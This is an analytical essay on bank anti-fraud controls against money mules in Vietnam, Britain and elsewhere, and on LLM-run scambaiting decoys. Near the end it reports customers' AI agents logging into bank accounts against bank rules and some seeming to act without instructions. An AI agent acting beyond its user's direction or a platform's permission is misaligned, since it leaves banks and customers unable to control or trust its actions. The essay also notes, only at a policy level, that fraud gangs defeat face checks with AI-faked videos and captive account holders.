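Forms, passcodes and security questions take a fraudster effort to get past. A face check or a branch visit requires a real person to be present, and other controls require a scarce object, such as a registered phone or SIM card. Holds on new accounts make the fraudster wait. Freezes, reversals and limits on turning money into cash keep him from moving the money out, so he can lose money he has already taken.

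Among these controls, only added effort raises labour costs. The others raise the price of an account or reduce its throughput, which are the other two parts of the earlier cost model.

| Control | What the fraudster must supply | Effect in the cost model | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Work | Raises labour per account | Does nearly all the work |
| Presence | A real person at the right moment | Raises the price of an account | Can persuade people to appear but can't appear for them |
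| Scarce object | A phone or a number | Raises the price of an account | Can operate the object but can't make it |
| Time | Patience, and sometimes money | Delays or reduces throughput | Can wait on thousands of accounts at once |
| Way out | Money that a bank keeps or returns | Reduces throughput | Can move the money sooner |

Real controls often combine these requirements. A passcode sent by text message takes a little effort to type in and also requires a phone number. A control can also change type. If software can produce a convincing video of an account holder, a face check no longer requires that person to be present and becomes a task an agent can do.

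### Vietnam's face check

Since 1 July 2024, Vietnamese bank customers have had to pass a biometric check, usually of the face, to send more than VND10 million (about $400) online at once or more than VND20 million in a day. The rule comes from a December 2023 decision (State Bank of Vietnam, 2024). Central Banking's *Vietnam mandates biometric verification for many online transactions* reports that customers also need the check for their first online transaction. VietNamNet (2024) quotes Pham Anh Tuan, who heads the central bank's payment department, as saying that the rule should stop fraudsters from using accounts they have rented, bought or borrowed.

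The check can stop a thief who has stolen a password from sending a large sum out of the victim's account. It does not stop the victim's payment in an authorised payment scam, because she is the real customer and shows her own face. It matters when the launderers try to move the money on, because the bank then asks for the mule's face.

Doanh Nghiep Hoi Nhap's *Significant drop in fraud cases following nearly three months of biometric authentication implementation* (2024) reported that banks recorded 700 fraud cases in August 2024, about 50% below the average for January to July, and that the number of accounts receiving fraud money fell by about 72%, to 682. A year later, *Nationwide banking data "cleanup" boosts digital payment security* (2025), from the state news agency VNA, reported that cases were down 59% and receiving accounts 52% from their level before the biometric authentication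 rule.

The table turns these percentages into approximate monthly numbers. It assumes that both reports used the same baseline, which they may not have done.

| | January–July 2024 average | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud cases | 1,400 | 700 | 570 |
| Accounts receiving fraud money | 2,400 | 682 | 1,170 |
| Accounts per case | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Over the second year, cases fell by almost a fifth while receiving accounts rose by about 70%. Launderers may have found ways to get accounts again, or spread each theft over more of them. Alternatively, banks may have become better at recognising mule accounts, since they began sharing a list of suspects in 2025.

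### How far to trust the Vietnamese figures

The baseline includes July, when the rule already applied, so the comparison slightly understates the fall. If July had as few cases and accounts as August, the fall from the January–June average was about 54% in cases and 75% in accounts.

Late reporting, by contrast, could make the fall look larger than it was. Tuan announced the August figures on 26 September, when some victims had probably not yet noticed or reported their losses. In Britain, about 16% of scam payments come to light more than three months after they happen. If Vietnamese banks count frauds by the date of the payment, the August figures were too low, but delays like Britain's could explain only part of such a large fall.

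The lack of a comparison group is more serious. Fraud might have fallen in August 2024 even without the rule, and one month is a short test. Comparing cases by transfer size would be a better test. If the face check caused the fall, thefts involving transfers above VND10 million should have fallen much more than other thefts. None of the published figures are broken down this way.

The data also come from the banks, which have an interest in reporting success. Their figures omit fraud that customers don't report or that banks classify as something else. One network that police broke up in early 2026 had more than 1,200 victims over about a year, equal to roughly one in six of the cases in the table at the 2025 rate. A single network could have had that large a share, but it seems more likely that the banks' figures leave out many cases.

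By 2025, the face check was also only one of several measures. Banks had checked 120.9 million customer records against chip-based identity cards or the national digital identity system, according to VNA. From January 2025, customers who had not registered their biometric data could transfer money only at a bank counter. VNA also lists higher penalties for misusing accounts and a programme to match phone subscribers with account holders. The 2025 figures therefore reflect all these measures together, and only the August 2024 figures give much evidence about the face check itself.

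The fall in accounts is still the best evidence for a presence check. Accounts fell more than cases, as expected from a rule that stops mules but not victims. The gangs could still contact as many victims as before, so their problem was probably collecting the money.

### Company accounts and borrowed faces

Fraudsters adapted within three months. In September 2024, Colonel Hoang Ngoc Bach of the cybercrime police warned that they were setting up shell companies and asking victims to pay into company accounts, which the new rule for personal accounts didn't cover. *Banks, regulators tighten security as high-tech fraud escalates* (2025), an article in the Ho Chi Minh City newspaper SGGP, reports that company accounts came under the biometric requirement in July 2025. By then, banks had matched the legal representatives of 711,000 company accounts, or 55% of the total.

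The rule also gave scammers a new pretext. Biometric Update reported that Vietcombank, a large Vietnamese bank, had warned of callers who posed as its staff and offered to help customers register their faces.

Other gangs targeted the face check itself. The Thai Binh gambling ring used AI videos of its account holders. According to SGGP, police have also warned about "farming", in which criminals hold people captive to use their faces for authentication. The organizers make the transfers from elsewhere, often from outside Vietnam, and the captive appears only when the bank requires a check. The report doesn't include the number of victims.

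The face check helps explain why gangs would go this far. A gang that can't imitate the seller's face now needs the seller for every large transfer, so buying an account has changed from a single purchase to a continuing service.

An account can send only about $800 a day without the holder's face, and up to the bank's limit with it. The accounts in the Ha Tinh case had limits of $38,000 to $114,000, roughly 50 to 140 times as much if those limits were daily. An account holder who can be produced on demand is therefore far more valuable to a gang than a password.

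Holding people costs the gang little by comparison. Suppose a captive costs $20 a day to guard and feed and has five accounts, about the average in the ring that sent collectors to the provinces. If each account moves $4,500 a day, the average in the Indian network, captivity adds less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each dollar moved.

A presence check can thus shift a gang's demand from people who run the accounts to people who can pass the check. Agents can choose the accounts, enter the transfers and keep the records, but the more money they have to move, the more people the gang needs to show their faces. Some gangs will pay these people and others will force them. This would be a bad outcome even if the check reduced fraud, and counts of fraud cases would not show it.

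Better detection of fake videos could increase the use of captive mules, because gangs that can no longer fake faces will need more real people. Banks could reduce this danger by treating a passed face check as weak evidence and continuing to monitor the account. A captive mule's account receives money from strangers and sends it on within minutes, just like a willing mule's.

### Lists of suspect accounts

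Vietnam's central bank also keeps a shared list of accounts that banks suspect of fraud or other violations. The system, called SIMO, warns customers who try to pay a listed account and lets them decide whether to proceed. Van Giang and Le Thanh (2025), in *Vietnamese banks block 300,000 suspicious transactions worth $57mn in fraud crackdown*, put the list at about 600,000 accounts in September 2025. Despite the headline, the system had warned nearly 300,000 customers but had not blocked their payments.

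The number of warnings has grown quickly since then. The December figures come from VietNamNet (2025), the March figures from VOV's *State Bank blocks nearly VND4 trillion in suspected fraudulent transactions* (2026) and the August figures from State Bank of Vietnam (2026).

| Total up to | Warned | Stopped or paused | Share that stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.13 million | 670,000 | 31% | VND2.57 trillion |
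| March 2026 | 3.5 million | 1.1 million | 31% | Nearly VND4 trillion |
| August 2026 | 4.9 million | 1.6 million | 33% | Over VND5.5 trillion |

By August 2026, customers had stopped transfers worth more than $200 million. The average stopped transfer was about VND3.4 million, or $135, a third of the amount that triggers a face check for a single transfer. The list therefore protects many small payments that the face check doesn't cover.

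Some of that money was probably never at risk. The central bank counts customers who "temporarily suspended" a payment together with those who cancelled it, and some who suspended a payment may have made it later. Others may have cancelled legitimate payments because the warning frightened them.

Two in three customers went ahead despite the warning. If the list is accurate, more than three million people sent money to a suspect account. If it isn't, many of them knew the payee and were right to ignore the warning. The central bank hasn't said how many of these payments were fraudulent. That number would show whether the list needs better data or the warnings need better wording. Some customers may also have believed a scammer over their bank, as Kathryn did.

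The list grew from 592,000 entries in December 2025 to more than 688,000 in March 2026, or about 28,000 a month, while banks' fraud reports imply only about 1,170 receiving accounts a month. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the March total also includes bank cards and merchants, banks may still be adding old cases, and some entries concern gambling or other offences. But if even a tenth of the new entries were working mule accounts, gangs would be using more than twice as many as the fraud reports suggest.

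A list can hurt a gang only if the victims' banks use it. VietNamNet (2026) reports that by late May 2026 only 12 of nearly 50 banks gave customers the warnings. VOV counts 149 institutions connected to the system, so most of them seem to supply data or consult the list without warning payers.

Where banks do use a list, it shortens account life, because a report at one bank makes the account less useful at all of them. Agents can't reverse this, but they may be able to get a replacement account. The list therefore works best alongside a control that makes new accounts expensive, such as the face check.

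### Making the receiving bank pay

Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to refund most victims of domestic authorised payment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the mule's bank each pay half. Before that, a voluntary code covered many victims' banks, but the banks that received the money generally paid nothing.

This is the most thoroughly studied change in this section. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which imposed the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The consultancy collected monthly data from 23 firms that handle 95% of British instant payments, interviewed banks, consumer groups and others, and compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023. So that reporting delays would not look like a fall in fraud, it counted only scams reported within six months when measuring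 value, and within three months when measuring numbers.

The value of these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. Losses per £1 million that customers sent fell from £181 to £116, so the decline was not due to people making fewer payments.

Every firm became subject to the rule at the same time, so Britain has no comparison group either. Frontier Economics instead compared firms with one another. Before the rule, scam money's share of all money received was 25 to 40 times as high at the firms with the highest shares as at those with the lowest. The high-share firms had the most to lose from paying half of each refund. The five with the highest shares cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%, and some of those made no progress.

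One would expect this pattern if liability made receiving banks look for mules, but one would expect part of it even without the rule. A firm with an unusually bad record in 2023 was likely to improve somewhat by chance, and firms with weak controls had more easy improvements left to make. Some firms were also under pressure from other regulators. Still, falls of 52% or more at all five of the worst firms are too large and consistent for chance to be a good explanation.

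The firms' accounts of their decisions also support the effect of liability. One that had not signed the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that its chief executive had led a review of fraud controls because of the new costs. It added machine-learning models, began to hold risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Another firm, which was already refunding victims, said that without the change in liability it would not have made major changes to its mule controls during another large project.

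The evaluation measured payments, not mule accounts. Banks could have received less scam money because they refused more mules, closed mule accounts sooner or held the payments. Refusing mules raises the price of an account, while the other two reduce throughput.

Banks still had difficulty stopping stolen money from leaving mule accounts. They recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims, about half the share that Florêncio and Herley guessed for American thefts. Fewer firms had improved their controls on money leaving mule accounts than on money entering them. The British gains therefore seem to come mostly from stopping payments before launderers receive the money, which is an advantage because agents could make launderers faster.

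Other measures may have contributed to the improvement. The evaluation left out a law on delaying suspicious payments and the expansion of a service that checks whether the payee's name matches the account. Frontier Economics argues that most of the name check's effect had already occurred, because the largest banks had offered it since 2020.

### Where the British fraud went

Some of the fraud seems to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on payments to accounts abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the increase would cancel more than half of the £73 million fall. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the international one counts scams in the year that banks recorded them.

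Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million. Frontier Economics doesn't subtract this increase because the data behind the £73 million already include most of it, and the growth began before the rule. The shift still matters because victims who pay in cryptocurrency bypass British mule accounts.

Low-value scams were another exception. The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in purchase scams and scams that ask for a fee in advance. Nobody has shown that AI caused the rise, but cheaper conversations with victims should make small thefts more profitable. The British rule also gives banks less reason to prevent these thefts, because the victim's bank may deduct up to £100 from each refund. A $70 delivery fee like the one in Squire's test is well below that, so both banks could owe nothing.

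Refunds might also have encouraged customers to be careless or to invent thefts, as Florêncio and Herley's imaginary customer does. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as invented, although a few suspected more than they could prove. Carelessness is also hard to find in the data. Over the first 18 months, banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care (PSR, 2026). Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the rule.

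Other countries make banks pay only if they failed in a duty. Pytlak and colleagues describe a Singaporean framework under which banks and phone companies cover a loss if they missed set precautions, and a Thai decree of April 2025 that also ties liability to standards. Australia can fine companies up to A$50 million for not taking reasonable steps against scams. A bank can satisfy such rules by taking the listed precautions, even if mules keep getting through, whereas the British rule charges it for each refundable theft. Pytlak and colleagues give no before-and-after figures for mule accounts in any of these countries.

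### Limits and waiting periods

Thailand has also tried to slow the money down. In 2025 it capped transfers at 50,000 baht (about $1,500) a day for accounts that banks consider risky or that have too little history. In 2026 it added a 24-hour pause on transfers of cryptocurrency and other digital assets to allow extra identity checks.

A daily limit gives the bank time to close an account, but it raises the gang's costs only if the bank acts quickly. In the earlier cost model, with free labour, a 10% commission and an account that costs $300, a gang pays 13 cents to move a dollar if the account carries $10,000. With a limit of $1,500 a day, the cost rises to 30 cents if the bank closes the account after one day. If the account survives for a week, it can carry $10,500 and the cost falls back to 13 cents.

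Cheap accounts also weaken the limit. At $50 each, an account that lasts one day adds only about three cents to the commission. A gang with agents could run hundreds of limited accounts at once, so the delay would hardly affect it, provided it could find hundreds of names to open them under.

Vietnam is trying a gentler version. The central bank has asked banks to let customers set a limit above which payments to new payees are delayed. A payee counts as new if it hasn't received that much from the customer in the past 12 months. The delay would give victims time to notice a contradiction or talk to family, as Josh did when he stopped to ask his parents. But customers must sign up in advance, and those who do are probably already more cautious than most.

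None of these sources measures the effect of a limit or a wait on its own. British firms told Frontier Economics that they had begun to delay some payments, but they did so alongside other measures, so the evaluation can't separate the effects.

### Fining mules and banning SIM farms

Regulators can also try to raise the price of an account by punishing people who lend theirs. In 2025, Vietnam's central bank was drafting rules that would increase the fine for renting out or lending an account to as much as VND200 million ($7,800), according to SGGP. The police ministry wanted to make the practice a crime.

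The effect of the fine depends on how often the authorities impose it. If Vietnam fined one mule in 75 the full $7,800, matching the British ratio of recorded offences to closed accounts, the average fine per mule would be about $104. A 10% commission on $4,500 is $450, so muling would still pay. To cancel that gain, the authorities would have to fine about one mule in 17.

Mules may overestimate the risk of a fine, in which case a smaller chance of one would be enough to deter them. But a fine can't deter people who don't know they are mules or people whom a gang forces to scan their faces. Harsh penalties might even make these people afraid to report what happened.

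Britain has instead targeted SIM farms, devices that hold many SIM cards so that one operator can send texts or receive verification codes on many numbers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to possess or supply one without a good reason. The Home Office's impact assessment, *Measures Impacting on Business*, describes an unlimited fine in England and Wales and an exception for suppliers who have checked their customers. The government planned for the ban to begin six months after the act became law.

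The ban is too recent for any published result. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports that data from a mobile network helped the National Crime Agency find and disrupt SIM farms in a trial, but it doesn't give a figure for the effect on fraud. The Cambridge index of verification prices could be used to measure the ban's effect. A British verification cost $0.10 before the ban, and if SIM farms kept it cheap, the price should now rise compared with the price in similar countries.

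*New rules to thwart text message scammers* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, gives another baseline. In it, 40% of mobile users said they had received a suspicious message in the past three months. That figure will be harder to interpret because Ofcom introduced new rules for mobile companies the same year.

The ban is a useful test of agents as well as fraudsters, because software can write a million texts but still needs numbers to send them from, and the law targets the machines that supply those numbers. During a debate in January 2026, the fraud minister called physical SIM farms the most immediate and proven risk, according to Comms Council UK (2026), a trade body for communications companies. Scammers can still buy numbers abroad or use internet messaging, so the ban should hinder them most where victims expect a British number.

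### What honest customers pay

Vietnam's face check barely affected the number of payments, which stayed at about 25 million a day. Viet Nam News (2024) reports that about 1.6 million of these daily payments were worth more than VND10 million. This amounts to about 48 million face checks a month, or nearly 70,000 for each of the 700 monthly cases that apparently disappeared.

If each check takes ten seconds, customers spend about 190 hours to prevent one reported case. If the true number of frauds prevented is ten times as high, the figure falls to 19 hours. Either amount of time may be worth spending to stop a theft of someone's savings, but customers spend it in small amounts that nobody records.

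The rules are much harder on some customers. People who can't or won't register their faces have to go to a bank counter, which is hardest for those who are ill or live far from a branch. VietNamNet (2025) reported that millions of accounts faced losing online services from 2026 because they lacked biometric data. The central bank also plans to close millions of accounts that have been inactive for at least three years, according to Vietstock's *SBV moves to close dormant bank accounts to curb financial fraud* (2026). Most of those accounts were opened legally, but closing them would leave gangs with fewer accounts to buy.

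British banks spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on fraud prevention, handling claims and reporting. Refund costs stayed the same overall because there was less fraud to refund, though they rose by 2.6% of revenue at one firm. Frontier Economics subtracts the extra spending from the £73 million fall in fraud to get a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If it also counts scams that victims have yet to report and attributes all the growth in international scams to the rule, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. The consultancy thinks the true benefit is larger, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

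Customers in Britain also face more questions and delays, mainly when they send money abroad, buy cryptocurrency or look like mules. Most seem to tolerate this, since the use of instant payments has kept growing. The harm is greater for honest customers whom banks wrongly take for mules. Liability makes such mistakes more likely, because a bank pays half the refund if it misses a mule but loses only one customer's business if it shuts out an innocent person. Andrea, whose bank froze her account, had moved stolen money, but the evaluation doesn't count people who lost their accounts without doing so.

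## Field trials and models of automated defence

Banks and researchers can also use agents as cheap labour. The most direct way is scambaiting, in which someone poses as a victim to waste a scammer's time or find out how he collects money. Volunteers used to do this by hand, one scammer at a time. An agent can keep up thousands of these conversations, and each scammer who tells it where to send money reveals a mule account that a bank could close.

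### Asking scammers where to send the money

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system that emailed 2,638 scammers over five months. The scammers' addresses came mostly from spam traps, email accounts that exist only to attract fraud. A ChatGPT-based model drafted the replies, and a person checked each one before it was sent. Siadati works at Cybera, a company that sells data on mule accounts it finds this way.

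Scammers gave their payment details in 466 conversations, or 17.7% of the total. Half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days and eight messages, and a fifth came within a day. The slowest took more than 120 days.

More than half of the scammers never answered, which was the most common failure. About half of these scammers had already abandoned their addresses, so the system would probably have done better if it had written sooner. Opening messages that got no answer were also, on average, more than twice as long as those that got one.

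About a third of the scammers who answered revealed an account. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's totals are inconsistent. It reports 32%, which fits 1,468 answers, but elsewhere it counts 1,285 answers, which would make the share 36%. The number of successes is also given as 509 in one section and 33 in another.

For the last 34 days, the human operators could edit the drafts as well as approve them. They left 69% unchanged, and the share of scammers who revealed an account was almost the same as before (17.3%, against 17.8%). Siadati and colleagues found that disclosures came faster with editing, but the period was too short for the slowest ones to appear. The human editors may therefore have added very little.

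The system sent about 20 messages for every success. If checking a message takes a minute, each success took 20 minutes of work, which costs $5 at $15 an hour. That is far less than the $300 a gang was assumed to pay for an account in the earlier cost model. But some of the 466 disclosures may have been for the same account, and some may have been for cryptocurrency wallets, which no bank can close. Siadati and colleagues say they passed the details to banks and the authorities, but they don't say how many accounts the banks closed.

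### Long scams reveal fewer accounts

Romance and investment scammers often spend weeks talking to a victim before asking for money, whereas email scammers ask early. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether decoys run by a language model could keep a conversation going that long. The researchers created 37 invented people on two social networks and waited for scammers to write to them. In seven weeks 4,725 scammers wrote, and the system talked to 568 of them. The analysed conversations averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. The language model cost about $2 a day at its peak.

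Very few of these scammers named an account. Cryptocurrency addresses appeared in 2.9% of conversations and accounts on the payment service Cash App in 3.7%, typically after 70 or more messages. Most scammers tested whether their target was real, and a fifth asked for a selfie. People supervised the conversations, as in *Anansi* (2026), a similar system for job scams in which a human steps in if the model's replies might look artificial.

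The scams with the largest losses therefore reveal the fewest accounts per conversation. In scam compounds, the decoy also has to fool senior specialists, who are practised at reading a target's reactions, as Gressel and colleagues report.

Commercial decoys work on a much larger scale. CommBank (2025), one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it would use thousands of bots from Apate.ai and use the information they gathered in its fraud controls. By October 2026, Apate's bots had held 2.5 million conversations and used up 17 years of scammers' time, according to Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*. That is about three and a half minutes per conversation, or half an hour for each of the 300,000 people who work in scam compounds by OHCHR's estimate. In a trial with the phone company TPG, described in 张's *假扮受害者* ("Posing as Victims"), the bots answered more than 280,000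 scam calls and occupied the callers for a little over 100 days, or about half a minute per call.

A gang that used agents would lose little this way, since 2.5 million text conversations would cost it less than $40,000 at Squire's prices. The accounts that the bots find are worth more to defenders, but nobody has published how many Apate's bots found. CommBank's customers lost 76% less to scams in the first half of 2025 than at the peak in late 2022, but 张 points out that the bank introduced several other protections over the same period.

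### A game with 50 mule accounts

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, published in November 2026, models what happens when both sides use agents. Siadati is one of its authors, and the 2025 trial informed its design. The scammer doesn't know whether he is talking to a victim or a decoy. After each exchange he sees a green, yellow or red signal and updates his belief p that the target is real:

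new p = p × P(signal | victim) ÷ [p × P(signal | victim) + (1 − p) × P(signal | decoy)]

Victims give a red signal 5% of the time and decoys 30%. A scammer who is at first 70% sure that his target is a real victim is 28% sure after one red signal. One green signal, which victims give 70% of the time and decoys 20%, would instead raise his confidence from 70% to 89%. He then decides whether to continue, press for payment or leave.

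The scammer loses 5 points for each exchange with a decoy and 20 for leaving, and gains 100 for a successful theft. The decoy gains 150 points if it obtains an account. Most of these values were chosen to produce plausible behaviour, and the results are not presented as forecasts.

The scammer starts the game with 50 mule accounts and the defenders with 1,000 email identities. The scammer loses an account whenever a decoy obtains it, and the defenders lose an identity when the scammer recognises it as a decoy. Neither side can replace its losses, and the game ends when one runs out.

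When decoys make up 30% of a scammer's targets, they get the scammer to reveal an account in 23% of their conversations. If decoys become more common, scammers grow suspicious and leave sooner. The number of accounts revealed per 1,000 conversations peaks at about 81, when 45% of targets are decoys. Scamming becomes unprofitable when decoys reach 55% to 60% of targets.

The model also lets scammers improve at detecting decoys and decoys improve at imitating victims, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

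| Scammer's detection | Decoy's imitation | Decoy conversations that reveal an account | Scammer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.9% | 14.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4% | 13.3 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 51.8% | 20.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 36.7% | 18.4 |

The paper concludes that defenders gain when both sides improve at the same pace. But on its "equal pace" path, the decoys are ahead at every step after the start, as in the last row, so the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Imitation still keeps some value, even against perfect detection.

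In the last column, scammers earn more when decoys obtain more accounts, because the scammers' score includes the time they spend on decoys but not the accounts they lose to them. Scammers who knew that each lost account would cost them $300 would be more careful.

### Which assumption matters most

Since the score leaves out lost accounts, the threshold of 55% to 60% depends on conversation being expensive. At the starting values, a scammer earns about 53 points from an average victim and loses 32 on an average decoy, so he would break even if decoys made up 62% of his targets and he didn't change his behaviour. If agents cut his loss on each decoy to an eighth, he would break even at about 93%. Defenders can't realistically reach that share, so cheap labour largely prevents them from making scams unprofitable by wasting scammers' time.

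The pool of accounts is then the only serious limit. In all 16 simulated campaigns, the scammer ran out of accounts before the defenders ran out of identities. Making contact eight times as fast only emptied the pool sooner, in two hours instead of 16, provided the number of decoys grew with the number of victims. If the scammer reaches eight times as many people and the defenders add no decoys, the scammer earns about seven times as much in total before the accounts run out.

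Both results depend on the assumption that a revealed account is lost at once and never replaced. I think this assumption matters more than any of the numbers. If a gang can buy more accounts, decoys raise its costs without stopping it. At the starting values, the gang loses one account for about every five successful thefts, so at $300 per account, decoys add $58 to the cost of each theft.

| Amount stolen from each victim | Share lost to replacing accounts, at $300 each | At $50 each |
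|---|---|---|
| $70 (Squire's delivery fee) | 83% | 14% |
| $500 (average complaint in the Indian network) | 12% | 2% |
| $17,000 (the victim in Bangladesh) | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Decoys could ruin small scams when accounts are expensive, but they would hardly affect large ones. These figures are sensitive to the model's assumption that about half of real victims pay. If fewer do, the gang loses more accounts per theft and decoys do more damage.

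The other half of the assumption, that a revealed account is lost at once, requires the bank to act immediately.

### Finding accounts and closing them

The best figures on how long mule accounts stay active after they are revealed come from companies that sell the data. Recorded Future's *The Money Mule Solution*, which advertises Cybera's data, says that Cybera collected more than 16,000 mule accounts in 72 countries in the second half of 2025. Of the accounts that its decoys encountered more than once, 28% were still active at least 30 days after Cybera first identified them. One account appeared in 25 conversations between September and December.

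The 28% probably overstates the problem, since an account that closes quickly is less likely to turn up twice. Recorded Future also doesn't say whether Cybera had told the banks, or whether "active" means the account still worked or only that scammers were still giving out its number. But scammers have little reason to keep giving victims a number that doesn't work, so many of these accounts were probably open.

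Investigating suspected mule accounts takes skilled labour. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a Singapore bank, that scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week for signs of muling. Three analysts can investigate only about 100 of them, and an analyst must review a customer before the bank acts. In December 2025 the analysts confirmed 89% of the cases the system chose, compared with 61% under the old rules.

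If nine in ten of the top 100 cases are mules, many of the next 100 probably are too. Finding suspects at OCBC is therefore no longer slower than reviewing them. Language models help by writing a short explanation of each alert. Analysts said these explanations made their first assessment easier, but the models sometimes exaggerated a figure tenfold. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) goes further and proposes an agent that would report scams and freeze accounts itself.

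Most banks may still struggle to find mules. In a survey by Incognia, which sells fraud detection, more than eight in ten fraud professionals said that institutions detect mule activity only after it happens (Biometric Update, *mule fraud rises as banks struggle with post onboarding identity checks*).

A shortage of analysts can't explain why accounts that decoys have already found stay open. Cybera's 16,000 accounts come to about 615 a week, which 19 analysts working at OCBC's pace could check. But the accounts are spread over many banks, and some banks may never learn which of theirs have been found unless they buy the data or belong to a sharing scheme like the one CommBank's *Australia's ecosystem approach to scams is attracting global attention* (2026) describes.

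Weighing evidence can also slow a bank down. A scammer's message shows that he wants money sent to an account, but not that the account holder knows about the scam, or even that the number is right. Once scammers expect decoys, they might give an innocent person's account number to a target they distrust. A bank that closed accounts because of one message would then punish that person. The earliest warnings are the hardest to act on because no stolen money has arrived yet. OCBC's analysts suggested watching such accounts for a few weeks, since many are used for fraud in that time.

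Britain's refund rule pushes banks to close mule accounts quickly, while the Studco ruling puts little pressure on American banks to do the same. Anti-money-laundering laws often forbid banks from telling customers that they have been reported, which makes it hard for innocent customers to learn what they need to disprove.

The risk of harming innocent customers is the main reason to keep a person in the process. OCBC's system produces 302 alerts a month with an error rate of 11%, so if the bank froze every flagged account, about 33 innocent customers would lose access to their money each month. At the same error rate, the 226,957 suspected mule accounts that British firms closed in a year would include about 25,000 belonging to innocent people. Some of them could go a month without a salary, as Andrea did. The data Ahmad and Deodhar used include dates for unfreezing accounts as well as freezing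 them, so Indian banks do reverse some decisions, but the paper doesn't report how often or how quickly.

A bank could hold an account's incoming payments for a day while an analyst reviews the case, instead of closing the account or doing nothing. This would prevent most of the harm to victims and harm an innocent customer much less than a closure. Agents could prepare the evidence overnight and help customers who appeal, leaving the decision to the analyst.

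### Customers with agents of their own

Banks have often treated software activity in an account as a sign of fraud. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that major American banks were finding AI agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission to log in, although this broke the bank's rules. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes Mills as saying that many customers had simply handed over a username or password. Some agents also telephoned call centres or seemed to act without instructions.

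Many of the banks couldn't tell whether the customer had directed an agent's actions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish an agent with permission from one that had gained access without it. Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking outside agents, said it had seen no "rogue" ones on its platforms. Pape (2026) had reported in June that banks' fraud controls weren't built for software acting as the customer (*Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

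Automation is a weaker sign of fraud when more honest customers use it. Suppose that 300 of a bank's 100,000 accounts are mule accounts, roughly the share that British banks closed in a year, and that software runs half of those 300. The table shows the chance that an account run by software is a mule account.

| Honest customers who use an agent | Honest accounts run by software | Mule accounts run by software | Chance that it is a mule account |
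|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 150 | 94% |
| 1% | 997 | 150 | 13% |
| 10% | 9,970 | 150 | 1.5% |

The mules behave the same way in every row. Honest customers make the sign worthless by doing what only criminals used to do.

Other signs weaken for the same reason. A customer who gives her password to an agent looks much like a mule who gives his to a herder, because in both cases someone or something else starts running the account. More than half of the professionals in Incognia's survey already found mule handovers harder to detect than many other kinds of fraud. Similar behaviour across accounts will also be a weaker sign of a gang once thousands of honest customers use the same commercial agent. Quick transfers may become ordinary too if people let agents move their pay into savings as soon as it arrives.

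Mills reports that most banks let agents view accounts but not move money, or are moving towards that policy. An automated transfer would then still break the rules, so part of the warning would remain. The policy may not last, because several executives accept that customers will want agents that can act for them. Banks could then require customers to register their agents, but a recruited mule could register one as easily as any other customer.

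Signs based on how money moves should stay useful longer. Only 16 of OCBC's 280 measures describe the device, session or channel, while most describe payments. The most informative measures were the customer's age, the number and newness of the accounts, and the balance between money coming in and going out. An honest customer's agent may pay bills at three in the morning, but an honest customer has no reason to have it receive money from a dozen strangers and send it abroad.

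A bank can see the payments made from an account but not who decided to make them. A mule could say that his agent made the transfers without asking him, and the bank would find that hard to disprove if it can't tell whose instructions the agent followed. This is more of a problem for penalising the account holder than for freezing the account, because the stolen money is there whoever moved it.
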